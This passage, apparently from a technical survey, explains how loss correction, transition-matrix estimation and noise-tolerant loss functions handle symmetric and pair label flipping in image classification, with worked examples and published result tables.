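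Both rows sum to 1, but the absolute values of their entries sum to 3.25 for symmetric flipping and 10 for pair flipping. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) uses this sum to measure how hard a corrupted dataset is to learn from. If the ordinary loss lies between 0 and B, the corrected loss can range over an interval 3.25·B wide under symmetric flipping and 10·B wide under pair flipping. The sum also multiplies the usual 1/√n term in the paper's upper bound on the error, so matching the bound for clean labels takes about 11 times as much data under symmetric flipping and 100 times as much under pair flipping.

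Their lower bound, which applies to every learner, is much less severe. It depends on how well the labels can separate the two classes that are easiest to tell apart. For symmetric flipping at 50%, it implies that a learner needs at least 2.25 times as much data. For pair flipping with four or more classes, it implies no need for extra data, because some pairs of classes, such as cat and fox, never receive the same label. The amount of extra data that pair flipping actually requires could lie anywhere in the wide gap between the two bounds. The upper bound also assumes a loss with a maximum value, which cross-entropy does not have.

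When the number of classes is even, the absolute values in each row of the pair inverse sum to 1/(1−2ε), which grows without limit as the flip rate ε nears 50%. At 50% there is no inverse, and each label occurs with probability q_j = (p_j + p_(j−1))/2, the average of two neighbouring class probabilities. Suppose there are ten classes and an input belongs to each odd-numbered class with probability 0.2. Every label then has probability 0.1. The same is true of an input that belongs to each even-numbered class with probability 0.2, so no calculation on the labels can tell the two inputs apart.

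With an odd number of classes, the pair-flipping matrix has an inverse even at a flip rate of 50%, because probabilities can't alternate all the way around the circle of classes. For five classes, the first row of the inverse at 50% is 1, −1, 1, −1, 1. Han and colleagues' five-class example of pair flipping is therefore easier to correct near 50% than the ten-class and 100-class datasets on which researchers usually test it.

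### Why negative weights make training unstable

The corrected loss for a single example can be negative, unlike the ordinary cross-entropy loss. As the network's predicted probability for the recorded label approaches 1, the ordinary losses for all the other labels grow without limit. Those losses have negative weights on balance in the corrected loss, so it falls without limit.

The gradient shows this more exactly. A network produces a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p_k. Ordinary training on label j changes the score of class k in proportion to the gap between p_k and a target, which is 1 for class j and 0 for the others. Under backward correction, the targets are row j of the inverse. For an image labelled "cat" under 45% pair flipping, they are 2.10 for "cat", −1.72 for "dog" and so on, which probabilities cannot reach. Among many similar images with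 independently flipped labels, the targets average out to the clean probabilities and training settles there. If the network is flexible enough to treat each image separately, the targets don't average out and its scores keep growing.

Feng and colleagues left backward correction out of their main analysis because its negative weights leave the loss with no lower limit and training is prone to collapse. *SIGUA* also reports that flexible networks drive the average corrected loss below zero and overfit. The paper proposes a version that keeps the average at or above zero, since the clean loss it estimates cannot be negative.

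*To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) connects these weights to label smoothing, which moves part of a label's weight to the other classes. With three classes and a smoothing rate of 0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A rate of −0.3 gives (1.2, −0.1, −0.1), which rewards the network for making the other two classes less likely. Backward correction for symmetric flips is smoothing with a negative rate, equal to −1.25 in the ten-class case at 50%. Random flips already spread the labels of similar images over the classes, as smoothing would, and the negative rate undoes that. The negative rate also makes the network more confident in its mistakes. Wei and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary cross-entropy, while the network is still learning the general pattern, and switching to negative weights later. Backward correction for pair flips is not equivalent to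 uniform smoothing because its weights differ from class to class.

Inverting the matrix can also cause numerical trouble. Patrini and colleagues point out that the weights may differ by orders of magnitude, and suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it. Mixing in 10% identity turns the 45% pair matrix into a 40.5% one and reduces the sum of the absolute weights from 10 to 5.3. This biases the correction, which now undoes fewer flips than took place.

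Patrini and colleagues also state a theorem that backward correction does not change the curvature of the loss in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones as they are. As in the logistic case, the correction changes only the part of cross-entropy that is linear in the scores. The theorem is too strong for networks with several layers, because their scores depend on products of weights from different layers. In these networks the curvature stays the same if only one layer's weights vary, but not in general. Patrini and colleagues leave open whether numerical trouble from the inversion or a change in the loss, especially its curvature, explains why forward correction often performs better.

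### Forward correction

Forward correction needs no inverse. Suppose the network's output p̂ is its estimate of the clean class probabilities. Passing it through the matrix gives q̂ = Tᵀp̂, the probabilities that the noisy labels would have if p̂ were right. The corrected loss is the ordinary cross-entropy between q̂ and the recorded label:

−log(T_1j·p̂_1 + T_2j·p̂_2 + … + T_Kj·p̂_K) for an example with label j

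Training adjusts the network to make q̂ fit the noisy labels, and after training the user discards T and reads the prediction from p̂.

Averaged over the noisy labels at an input, cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the best q̂ is the true noisy distribution q = Tᵀp. If T has an inverse, only the clean distribution p produces that q̂. The network that minimises the forward loss on noisy data therefore also minimises the ordinary loss on clean data, provided that the family of networks includes one that outputs p at every input.

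Patrini and colleagues note that this is a weaker guarantee than the one for backward correction because it covers only the minimiser. Forward correction can rank two imperfect networks in the wrong order. For example, with ten classes and 45% pair flipping, two networks might classify a picture that is certainly a cat. Network A gives probability 0.80 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog". Network B gives 0.82 to "cat" and 0.18 to the class before "cat" in the circle. B has a lower loss than A on the clean label (0.198 against 0.223) but a higher average forward loss (0.796 against 0.791). Backward correction would rank them correctly on average. The difference matters mostly for simple models that cannot represent the true probabilities.

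If a network gives a cat picture a probability of 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the nine other classes, its ordinary loss on the clean label is 0.09. The table shows the network's loss when the picture keeps its label and when the label has flipped to "dog", for symmetric flips at 50% and pair flips at 45%.

| Loss | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Average over the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
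| Ordinary, symmetric flips | 0.09 | 4.61 | 2.35 |
| Ordinary, pair flips | 0.09 | 4.61 | 2.12 |
| Backward, symmetric flips | −4.98 | 5.17 | 0.09 |
| Backward, pair flips | −4.87 | 6.16 | 0.09 |
| Forward, symmetric flips | 0.78 | 2.81 | 1.79 |
| Forward, pair flips | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Backward correction recovers the clean loss of 0.09 exactly, but as the average of two numbers that are each at least about 50 times as large in magnitude. In this example, the corrected loss varies by about the same amount under the two matrices, because the network gives the nine wrong classes equal probability and most of the alternating pair weights cancel. They don't cancel if the network's probabilities also alternate, with 0.19 for odd-numbered classes and 0.01 for even-numbered ones. The corrected loss under pair flipping is then −11.6 for the label "cat" (class 1) and 17.9 for "dog" (class 2),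 compared with −0.2 and 6.4 under symmetric flipping.

Forward correction greatly reduces the loss on a flipped label, especially under pair flipping. For a cat labelled "dog", the noisy probability of "dog" under the pair matrix is 45% of the 0.91 predicted for "cat" plus 55% of the 0.01 predicted for "dog", or 0.415. Under the symmetric matrix it is only 0.06, because a flipped cat could have received any of nine labels.

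The gradient of the forward loss has the same form as before, but its targets are valid probabilities. Feng and colleagues derive each target as the probability of that true class given the recorded label and the network's current prediction. For the cat labelled "dog" under pair flipping, the target for "cat" is 0.4095/0.415, or 0.99, so the wrong label pushes the network's probability for "cat" up from 0.91. Under symmetric flipping the target is 0.84, which pushes the probability down slightly, whereas without correction the target would be 0.

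A third method, reweighting, keeps the ordinary loss but weights each example by the ratio of the clean to the noisy probability of its label. In the example with pair flips, the picture labelled "dog" would get a weight of 0.01/0.415, or 0.02, and the one labelled "cat" a weight of 0.91/0.505, or 1.8. The weights are never negative, and on average they too reproduce the clean loss, but calculating them requires the clean probabilities that the network is trying to learn. Bae, Shin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* that these probabilities are usually taken from the partly trained network, and that wrong estimates give wrong weights. Their own method draws training examples in proportion to the ratios instead of weighting the loss.

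### What forward correction leaves unsolved

The inverse of T still affects the result when the formula doesn't contain it. Bae and colleagues show that if the network's estimate of the noisy probabilities is slightly off, the error in its clean probabilities is that error multiplied by the inverse of T. With ten classes, symmetric flips at 50% multiply every error by 2.25. Pair flips at 45% multiply errors by up to ten, and the most enlarged are those that alternate between too high and too low from one class to the next.

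Memorisation is a further problem, because the guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network may see each image only once, with one label. Feng and colleagues show that the forward loss for a single example is lowest when the network puts all the probability on the class with the largest entry in the recorded label's column of T. For both matrices, when the flip rates are below their limits, that class is the recorded label. A network that fits the cat labelled "dog" in isolation therefore predicts "dog" with certainty, as it would without correction.

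The correction reduces the gain from memorising. For a picture of a cat mislabelled "dog", the forward loss under 45% pair flipping is 0.80 if the network is certain of "cat" and 0.60 if it is certain of "dog". Under 50% symmetric flipping, the losses are 2.89 and 0.69. Without correction, the loss would be infinite for "cat" and zero for "dog".

Toner and Storkey, in *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*, use this to detect overfitting. With two classes and 40% flips, a network that identifies the true class of every example, but not which labels have flipped, has an average forward loss of 0.673. A network that memorises every label reaches 0.511. On a large dataset, any training loss below 0.673 therefore suggests that the network has begun to fit individual flips. They propose using this value as a floor and reversing the training steps whenever the loss on a batch of examples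 drops below it.

### Flip rates of one half and above

When the flip rate is above 50%, a learner without the matrix can't recover the true classes from pair-flipped labels. At 60%, the labels are the same as if every image belonged to the next class and 40% of labels had been flipped back to the previous one. For example, if 60% of cat pictures are labelled "dog" and the rest "cat", the learner can't tell whether they show cats with 60% of labels wrong or dogs with 40% wrong, even with more examples of the same kind.

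When the matrix is known, the loss can be corrected even if most labels are flipped. At a 60% flip rate, the pair matrix has an inverse, and for ten classes the absolute weights in each row of that inverse sum to 5, the same as at 40%. At 100%, every label is one place off, and the inverse moves it back without requiring more data than clean labels would. Natarajan and colleagues assume that the two flip rates add up to less than 1, but their formula also works when the sum is greater than 1. With two classes and 80% flips, it gives −0.33 times the loss for the recorded label plus 1.33 times the loss for the other label. This is equivalent to reversing every label and then correcting for 20% flips. Van Rooyen and Williamson require only that the rates don't add up to exactly 1.

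Forward correction can still work for many inputs when the flip rate is exactly 50%, even though the ten-class pair matrix then has no inverse. A picture that is certainly a cat gets the labels "cat" and "dog" in equal shares, and one that is certainly a dog gets "dog" and "fox". The only way to change the clean probabilities without changing the mix of labels is to add some amount to every odd-numbered class and take the same amount from every even-numbered one, or the reverse. If at least one class of each kind has a probability of zero, either change would make a probability negative, which a network can't output. The best forward-corrected prediction is then unique and correct.

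## Theory: estimating the matrix from flipped data

Loss correction requires the matrix T, but someone who receives a mislabelled dataset usually has only the inputs and their noisy labels. With enough data, they can estimate the noisy class probabilities q at every input, but they can't determine T from q alone, because many combinations of T and clean probabilities p produce the same q.

### One set of labels, several matrices

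Suppose that among many similar photographs, 56% are labeled "cat", 38% "dog" and 6% "fox". The photographs could all clearly show cats, with labels that went through pair flipping twice, first at 30% and then at 20%. They could also be blurred, each with a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog, with labels that went through pair flipping once, at 20%. Or the labels could be unflipped and the photographs ambiguous between the three animals.

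Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, give the general rule. If T is the product UV of two transition matrices, then

q = Tᵀp = Vᵀ(Uᵀp)

so flipping by V with clean probabilities Uᵀp gives the same labels as flipping by T with clean probabilities p. Setting V to the identity matrix gives the explanation without any flips. All these explanations fit the noisy labels equally well, so a network that learns T and p together from cross-entropy alone can settle on any of them. Choosing between them takes an assumption about the clean probabilities.

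### Anchor points

The usual assumption is that every class has an anchor point, an input that belongs to the class with certainty. At an anchor point for "cat", p is 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, so q equals the "cat" row of T. One anchor point per class therefore gives the whole matrix.

The noisy labels also help to find the anchor points. At any input, the probability of the noisy label "cat" is a weighted average of the entries in the "cat" column of T, with the clean probabilities as weights. If the diagonal entry is the largest in its column, this average is highest when all the weight is on "cat". Symmetric and pair matrices both meet this condition when their flip rates are below their limits. If the data contain an anchor point for "cat", it is then the input most likely to carry that noisy label.

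Patrini and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels with the ordinary loss, so that its outputs estimate q.
2. Run it on a large set of inputs, which need no labels, and find the input with the highest output for each class i.
3. Copy the network's outputs at that input into row i of the estimated matrix.
4. Train again with backward or forward correction, using the estimate.

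The procedure needs anchor points and accurate estimates of q, and Patrini and colleagues thought accurate estimates were the harder assumption to justify. In most experiments they used the input at the 97th percentile of estimated probability for each class, because the input with the highest probability is more likely to be a fluke. This rule did very poorly on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class, so they used the highest there.

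Overconfidence is a serious problem for this estimator. A network that has started to memorise its labels gives a probability near 1 to whatever label it saw, so the estimated matrix comes out close to the identity. Zhang and colleagues measured the error in the matrix as half the sum of the absolute errors in each row, averaged over the rows, on a scale from 0 to 100. Under 40% pair flipping, an estimate of no flips scores 40. The anchor-point estimate scored 39.7 on MNIST, 39.1 on CIFAR-10 and 39.8 on CIFAR-100, so it missed almost all the noise.

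Even small errors in the estimated matrix can change which class is inferred as most likely. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives a five-class example in which a 2% change to the matrix, confined to two entries, changes the inferred most likely class from 4 to 3.

### Weaker assumptions

If no input is a perfect example of a class, the most confident one gives a blend of the matrix's rows. Under 45% pair flipping, a picture that is a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1 is labeled "cat" 49.5% of the time, "dog" 46% and "fox" 4.5%. The true row for "cat" is 55%, 45% and 0%. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* introduces T-revision, which starts from this imperfect estimate and adds a matrix of adjustments, trained together with the network on a reweighted loss. It uses held-out noisy labels to decide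 when to stop training. Those labels can't distinguish between explanations that produce the same q, so errors in the initial estimate may remain after the revision.

*Dual T* (2020) reduces the need for accurate probabilities. It splits T into a step from the true class to the class the network predicts, and a step from the predicted class to the noisy label. It estimates the first step from the network's outputs at the anchor points and the second by counting the noisy labels in each predicted class. Suppose an overconfident network gives the clearest cat 99% for "cat" and 1% for "dog", but 45% of the images it classifies as cats carry the label "dog". If dogs and foxes follow the same pattern, multiplying the two steps gives a "cat" row of 54% "cat" and 45% "dog", which is nearly right.

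This works because the network is overconfident. If its probabilities were exactly correct, the first step would already account for all the flips, and the counting step would apply them again, giving T² instead of T. The proof in *Dual T* rules out this case by assuming that the error in the probabilities is at least as large as the errors from counting and from predicting the noisy labels.

Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating q separately by training the network and T together. Among the explanations that fit, their method, total-variation regularisation, favours the one whose predictions for random pairs of inputs are furthest apart on average. Flips always bring class probabilities closer together, so the true clean probabilities are the most spread out of all the candidates. For example, the class probabilities for an unmistakable cat and an unmistakable dog are a distance of 1 apart,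 measured as half the sum of absolute differences, and 30% pair flipping reduces this to 0.7. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to T if the data contain anchor points for every class, although the method doesn't have to find them.

*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) weakens the anchor-point assumption with a method called volume minimisation. The rows of T are the corners of a region that contains every possible q. With three classes, this region is a triangle. The method finds the smallest such region that fits the noisy labels. Inputs need not reach the corners if they are "sufficiently scattered", meaning spread widely enough to determine the sides of the region. Data with anchor points is a special case of this condition.

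Zhang and colleagues compared several of these methods under 40% pair flipping, using the score described above:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no flips | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Anchor points | 39.7 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| T-revision | 39.9 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Dual-T | 3.9 | 19.4 | 33.3 |
| Total variation, T by gradient descent | 39.3 | 1.6 | 37.8 |
| Total variation, T from a running count | 2.1 | 8.5 | 29.5 |

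The last two rows differ only in how they update T. The running count compares the network's predictions with the noisy labels during training. No method did well on CIFAR-100. The method with the lowest error there still had an error of 22 on clean labels, so it estimates many flips that never happened.

### Trusted labels

A set of examples with reliable labels removes the ambiguity. Gold loss correction, from *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018), trains a network on the noisy labels, then averages its outputs over the trusted examples of each class to get that class's row of the matrix. If the trusted examples also have noisy labels, the matrix can be estimated by counting how often each noisy label occurs in each true class. Patrini and colleagues did this for Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing images with noisy labels, using 50,000 images that had both kinds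 of label.

Counting requires many doubly labelled examples when the margin is small. At 45% pair flipping, the margin is 0.10, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 2,500 doubly labelled examples per class. For CIFAR-10, that is half of the training images.

Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues (2020), in *TrustNet*, use trusted labels for 10% of the training data. They train one network to predict the true class from the noisy label and another network's prediction, which amounts to learning to reverse the flips. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, use no trusted labels. They collect examples whose labels match the predictions of two networks, one trained on all the data and the other only on the examples collected so far. They then count the flips using the second network's class probabilities in place of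 the true classes. The accuracy of their estimate depends on how well the networks learn the general pattern before they memorise the wrong labels.

### One selection rule per class

De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, keep the idea of anchor points but read each row from a group of inputs instead of a single one. For each class j, they:

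1. Find a rule that accepts some inputs and rejects the rest, so that as few accepted inputs as possible have a label other than j. The rule must accept at least a share γ of all inputs.
2. Count the noisy labels of the accepted inputs. The share with label i is the estimate of T_ji.

If the rule for "cat" accepts 250 images, 138 labeled "cat" and 112 labeled "dog", the "cat" row is 55% and 45%. The method only has to pick out a group of images that nearly all truly belong to one class, not estimate a probability for each image.

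De Juan and colleagues give two ways to find the rule. Both use half the data to train classifiers and the other half to choose a rule and count labels. The threshold method trains a classifier to separate label j from all the others, ranks the inputs by its score, and picks the cutoff that gives the highest share of label j among the inputs it keeps. The second method trains a classifier with a penalty of 1 for accepting an input with another label and c for rejecting any input. It tries about 20 values of c and picks the one that gives the highest share of label j among the accepted inputs.

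In tests on CIFAR-10, the share of label j in the group fluctuated when the rule accepted very few images, levelled off near T_jj as it accepted more, and dropped once images of other classes came in. The best cutoff is at the end of the level stretch, where the group is as large as it can be without including other classes.

### The error bound

De Juan and colleagues describe their result as the first finite-sample guarantee for estimating T, meaning one that holds for a given number of examples and not just in the limit. They put the true class in the columns. With the true class in the rows, as in the matrices above, the bound for row j is

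largest error in the row ≤ C·(R + e) + √(2·ln(K/δ)/a)

with probability at least 1−δ, where

C = 2 / (T_jj − the largest other entry in column j)

Here a is the number of accepted inputs, and R is the smallest share of them that could come from other classes under any rule that accepts a share γ of inputs. If anchor points exist, R approaches zero as γ shrinks. Otherwise, it leaves a bias that more data can't remove. Finally, e is the share of accepted inputs with a label other than j under the chosen rule, minus the same share under the best rule.

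They also prove a similar bound for the anchor-point estimator, with an added term for the error in q at the chosen input. In the worst case, this error shrinks very slowly when inputs have many features. With 16 features and probabilities that change smoothly, it can fall as slowly as n^(−1/18), so halving it would take about 260,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for the counting error.

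C depends on differences between entries in the same column, while the diagonal margin is a difference between entries in the same row. For symmetric and pair flipping, the column and row differences are equal, so C is 2 divided by the diagonal margin. With ten classes, C is 4.5 for symmetric flips at 50% and 20 for pair flips at 45%. The two differences can be unequal for other matrices. For example, if an attacker relabels a random 30% of the data as class 1, the diagonal margin is 0.40 for the other classes, but the difference within each column is 0.70, so C is 2.9.

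The constant is large because pair flips make an impure group look almost pure. Suppose the rule for "dog" accepts a group that is 90% dogs and 10% cats. Under 45% pair flipping, 55% of dogs and 45% of cats carry the label "dog", so 54% of the group carries that label, one point less than in a pure group. With 250 images, chance alone moves this share by about three points. Under 50% symmetric flipping, only 5.6% of cats carry the label "dog", and the same impurity lowers the share from 50% to 45.6%.

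T is therefore hardest to estimate under pair flips, which is also when a learner needs it most. Pair flips move the class boundaries, unlike symmetric flips. As the pair flip rate approaches 50%, C grows without limit, which fits the poor accuracy of loss correction with an estimated T at 45% pair flips.

The constants in the bound are also large. For MNIST, the counting term of the cost method is about 0.07, most of the 0.10 margin at 45% pair flipping, even if the rule accepts every image of a class in the counting half. The corresponding term for the threshold method is larger than 1 unless the rule accepts more than 19,000 images, and MNIST has only about 7,000 per class. The bound is more useful for showing how the error depends on the margin and the amount of data than for certifying a particular estimate.

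### Tests on Letter and MNIST

De Juan and colleagues tested both methods with 50% symmetric flips on Letter, which has 20,000 examples of 26 letters, and with 20% flips to a neighbouring class on MNIST. As the number of examples grew, the errors of both methods fell at about the same pace as those of an oracle, while the anchor-point estimate stopped improving. The oracle started from the true matrix and used features learned from clean data.

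Their results at higher flip rates are more mixed. This table gives the average error per entry of T when 45% of labels flip. The flips are close to pair flipping, with flipped labels from class 1 changing to class 2 and those from every other class changing to the class before it.

| Dataset | Assume no flips | Anchor points | Threshold method | Cost method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.090 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
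| MNIST | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| Letter | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Satellite (six classes) | 0.150 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

With 20% symmetric flips and the same classifiers, both new methods beat the anchor-point estimate on all four datasets. At 45%, the threshold method does worse than the anchor-point estimate on three of the four datasets, and the cost method does worse on one. On the Letter dataset, the anchor-point estimate is worse than assuming no flips.

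Even the best result at 45% leaves considerable uncertainty. An average error of 0.008 over the ten entries of a row on MNIST adds up to 0.08. If this error is split equally between the two nonzero entries, the estimated margin could be 0.02 or 0.18 instead of 0.10. The absolute weights in backward correction would then sum to 50 or 5.6 instead of 10.

### When an attacker chooses the examples

All the estimators that use only noisy labels assume that flips strike typical and untypical examples of a class at the same rate. A poisoner can break this assumption by relabelling a small share of the data. Suppose careless labelling has already caused 20% pair flips in a dataset of 50,000 images in ten equal classes. An attacker then relabels the 600 most typical cats as dogs, which is 1.2% of the dataset. All of those cats now carry the label "dog", compared with 80% of the real dogs, so a rule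 that looks for the purest group of "dog" labels may select the cats. De Juan and colleagues required a rule to accept at least 250 images from the counting half of a dataset this size, and the relabelled cats would meet that minimum because about 300 of them would be in that half. The estimated "dog" row would then show no flips, although 20% of dogs carry the label "fox".

The attack also removes the best anchor points for "cat". *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* tested a milder version by deleting the most typical 20% of each class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 before 50% symmetric flipping. Forward correction with the estimated matrix lost 3.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on CIFAR-100. Part of the loss comes from having fewer images, since co-teaching, which doesn't use a matrix, also lost 2.4 and 1.3 points.

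In the cat example, trusted labels would reveal only the average flip rate, with about 30% of all cats now labeled "dog". Forward correction then applies this rate to every cat. Among the most typical cats the actual rate is 100%, so the network still learns to call them dogs. Among the other cats it is only 20%, so the correction is too strong and moves the decision boundary into the dogs.

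## Theory and tests: losses that tolerate flips without the matrix

Loss correction needs an accurate estimate of T, which is hardest to get under heavy pair flipping. Some losses don't need T, because the classifier that minimises them on noisy labels also classifies clean examples as well as possible. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, showed that a loss counting mistakes tolerates flips well, and that squared error does so only when every example has the same flip rate. Minimising the number of mistakes directly is impractical, so later work looked for losses that are equally tolerant and work with gradient training.

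### A constant sum over the labels

Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry gave a condition for two classes in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014), and Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, extended it to K classes. Take one prediction, compute its loss for each possible label, and add up the results. The loss meets the condition if the total is the same number C for every prediction:

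L_1 + L_2 + … + L_K = C

Researchers call such a loss symmetric. The word describes the loss here, not the flips.

Under symmetric flipping, an example of true class i keeps its label with probability 1−ε and receives each wrong label with probability ε/(K−1). With a symmetric loss, the losses for the wrong labels add up to C − L_i, so the average loss over the flips is

(1−ε)·L_i + ε/(K−1)·(C − L_i) = m·L_i + εC/(K−1)

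where m = 1−εK/(K−1) is the diagonal margin. Averaged over all examples, the noisy loss is therefore the clean loss times m, plus a constant. As long as m is positive, any two networks rank in the same order on noisy and clean data, as they do under backward correction, but the learner doesn't need to know ε. Backward correction would only rescale and shift such a loss.

Mean absolute error sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and a target that is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. This equals 2−2p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded label. The table gives three losses for the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the sum for a more confident prediction.

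| Loss | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Sum | Sum for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Squared error | 0.14 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 2.62 | 3.88 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.36 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 4.27 | 9.23 |

Summed over all K possible labels, mean absolute error is always 2K−2. The same sum for cross-entropy grows without limit as the network becomes certain, so confident predictions incur a large loss on flipped labels. With three classes and 40% symmetric flips, cross-entropy on a clear picture of class 1 is lowest at the prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and mean absolute error is lowest at (1, 0, 0). Both predictions put class 1 first, so a flexible network with unlimited data classifies equally well with either loss. The constant sum matters for models too limited to match the noisy probabilities at every input.

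### Why pair flips break the argument

Under pair flipping, the average loss for an example of class i is

(1−ε)·L_i + ε·L_(i+1)

With pair flipping, only one wrong label appears, so C − L_i can't replace the loss on that label, and the noisy loss depends on which wrong class receives the network's remaining probability. Suppose 45% of cats carry the label "dog". On a picture that is certainly a cat, a network that gives all its probability to "dog" has an average absolute error of 1.10. A network that gives 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to "fox" has 1.12, so minimizing the loss favors the wrong answer. With ten classes and 50% symmetric flips, the first network has an error of 1.89 and the second 1.18, so the loss favors the second.

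Ghosh and colleagues recover a weaker guarantee by replacing L_i with C minus the other losses. For pair flips, the average becomes

(1−ε)·C − (1−2ε)·L_(i+1) − (1−ε)·(the sum of the losses for the other wrong labels)

Below a flip rate of 50%, both multipliers are positive, so the noisy loss falls as the losses for wrong labels rise. The guarantee has four conditions:

- The losses for all K labels add up to C.
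- Each single loss lies between 0 and C/(K−1).
- In every row of T, the diagonal entry is larger than any other entry, which for pair flips means ε < 50%.
- The best classifier in the family has a clean loss of exactly zero.

A classifier with zero clean loss has the maximum loss on every wrong label, so no other classifier can do better on noisy labels. Mean absolute error meets the first two conditions, with a maximum of 2. The last condition, which Ghosh and colleagues call restrictive, requires every input to belong to one class with certainty, and the family to include a network that predicts each input's class with certainty.

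Mean absolute error can fail on ambiguous inputs. At any input, its average is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most common noisy label. Under 45% pair flipping, that label is "dog" for blurred photographs that are 70% likely to show a cat, so minimizing the loss makes the network predict "dog" with certainty. The class boundary moves exactly as it does for a learner that ignores the flips.

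Ghosh and colleagues tested the losses with small networks on two image and four text datasets. On MNIST with 60% symmetric flips, test accuracy was 98.0% with mean absolute error and 58.9% with cross-entropy. They also drew random class-conditional matrices with the largest entries on the diagonal. With these matrices, mean absolute error reached 97.1% and cross-entropy 57.8% on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the two losses reached 61.4% and 49.0%. Random matrices spread the flips over many classes, so they are only a loose test of pair flipping.

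A loss computed from many examples at once can avoid these conditions. *L_DMI* (2019) presents one that is provably robust to any class-conditional flips, without knowledge of T, as long as the determinant of T isn't zero. The loss uses the determinant of a table that compares the network's predictions with the noisy labels. Flips multiply this determinant by the determinant of T, which is the same for every network, so the ranking of networks doesn't change. However, renaming the predicted classes doesn't change the determinant's size, so the learner needs another source of information, such as earlier training with cross-entropy, to match predictions to class names.

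### Why mean absolute error learns slowly

Training raises the score of the recorded label in proportion to 1−p under cross-entropy and 2p(1−p) under mean absolute error, where p is the probability the network gives that label. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so the two values are 0.99 and 0.02. At p = 0.5, both are 0.5. Under mean absolute error, an example at p = 0.5 therefore counts about 25 times as much as one the network hasn't begun to learn.

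This slowness is also a source of the robustness, because any example with a low p barely affects training, whether it is a cat labelled "dog" or a correctly labelled example of a class that the network hasn't learned yet.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, compared cross-entropy with mean absolute error on clean CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy reached 39.9% test accuracy after seven passes through the data, while mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% in 2,000 passes. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts its steps to the size of the gradients, so small gradients alone probably don't explain the gap.

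### Two compromises

Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy, which has a setting q between 0 and 1:

(1 − p^q)/q

The generalized cross-entropy loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model assigns to an example's given label. It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and at q = 1 it equals 1 − p, half the mean absolute error. Compared with cross-entropy, it multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. At the usual q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.01 keeps 4% of its influence, compared with 1% at q = 1.

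The loss summed over all labels isn't constant, but it has limits. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the sum stays between 11.4 and 12.9. Zhang and Sabuncu use these limits to bound the harm from symmetric flips. At 50% flips, the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels has a clean loss at most 0.18 above the lowest possible, on a scale where the loss can reach 1.43. At 80%, the bound is 1.14, which guarantees very little.

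Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, started from a different observation. With 40% symmetric flips on CIFAR-10, a network trained with cross-entropy reached over 90% accuracy on its best class and only about 60% on its worst, so it was learning hard classes too little as well as memorising wrong labels. They added a second cross-entropy with the label and the prediction exchanged. That term takes the logarithm of the label's zeros, which they replace with a negative constant A. The total is

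α·(−log p) + β·|A|·(1−p)

The first term speeds up learning, and the second is a multiple of mean absolute error. "Symmetric" in the name refers to the exchange, as the loss summed over labels is not constant. In the same test, accuracy rose to 75% on the worst class and 95% on the best.

The table shows test accuracy from both papers at a flip rate of 40%. "Similar classes" means the CIFAR-10 pattern of Patrini and colleagues, which changes only 20% of all labels at this rate. The last row is for swaps between two classes in each group of five, which change about 16% of all labels.

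| Test | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error | Generalised | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, CIFAR-10, symmetric flips | 81.9% | 67.0% | 87.1% | – |
| 2018, CIFAR-10, similar classes | 80.1% | 45.5% | 76.7% | – |
| 2018, CIFAR-100, symmetric flips | 48.2% | 9.0% | 61.8% | – |
| 2018, CIFAR-100, pair flips | 42.7% | 8.2% | 47.2% | – |
| 2019, CIFAR-10, symmetric flips | 78.7% | – | 82.4% | 85.3% |
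| 2019, CIFAR-10, similar classes | 78.5% | – | 75.3% | 80.6% |
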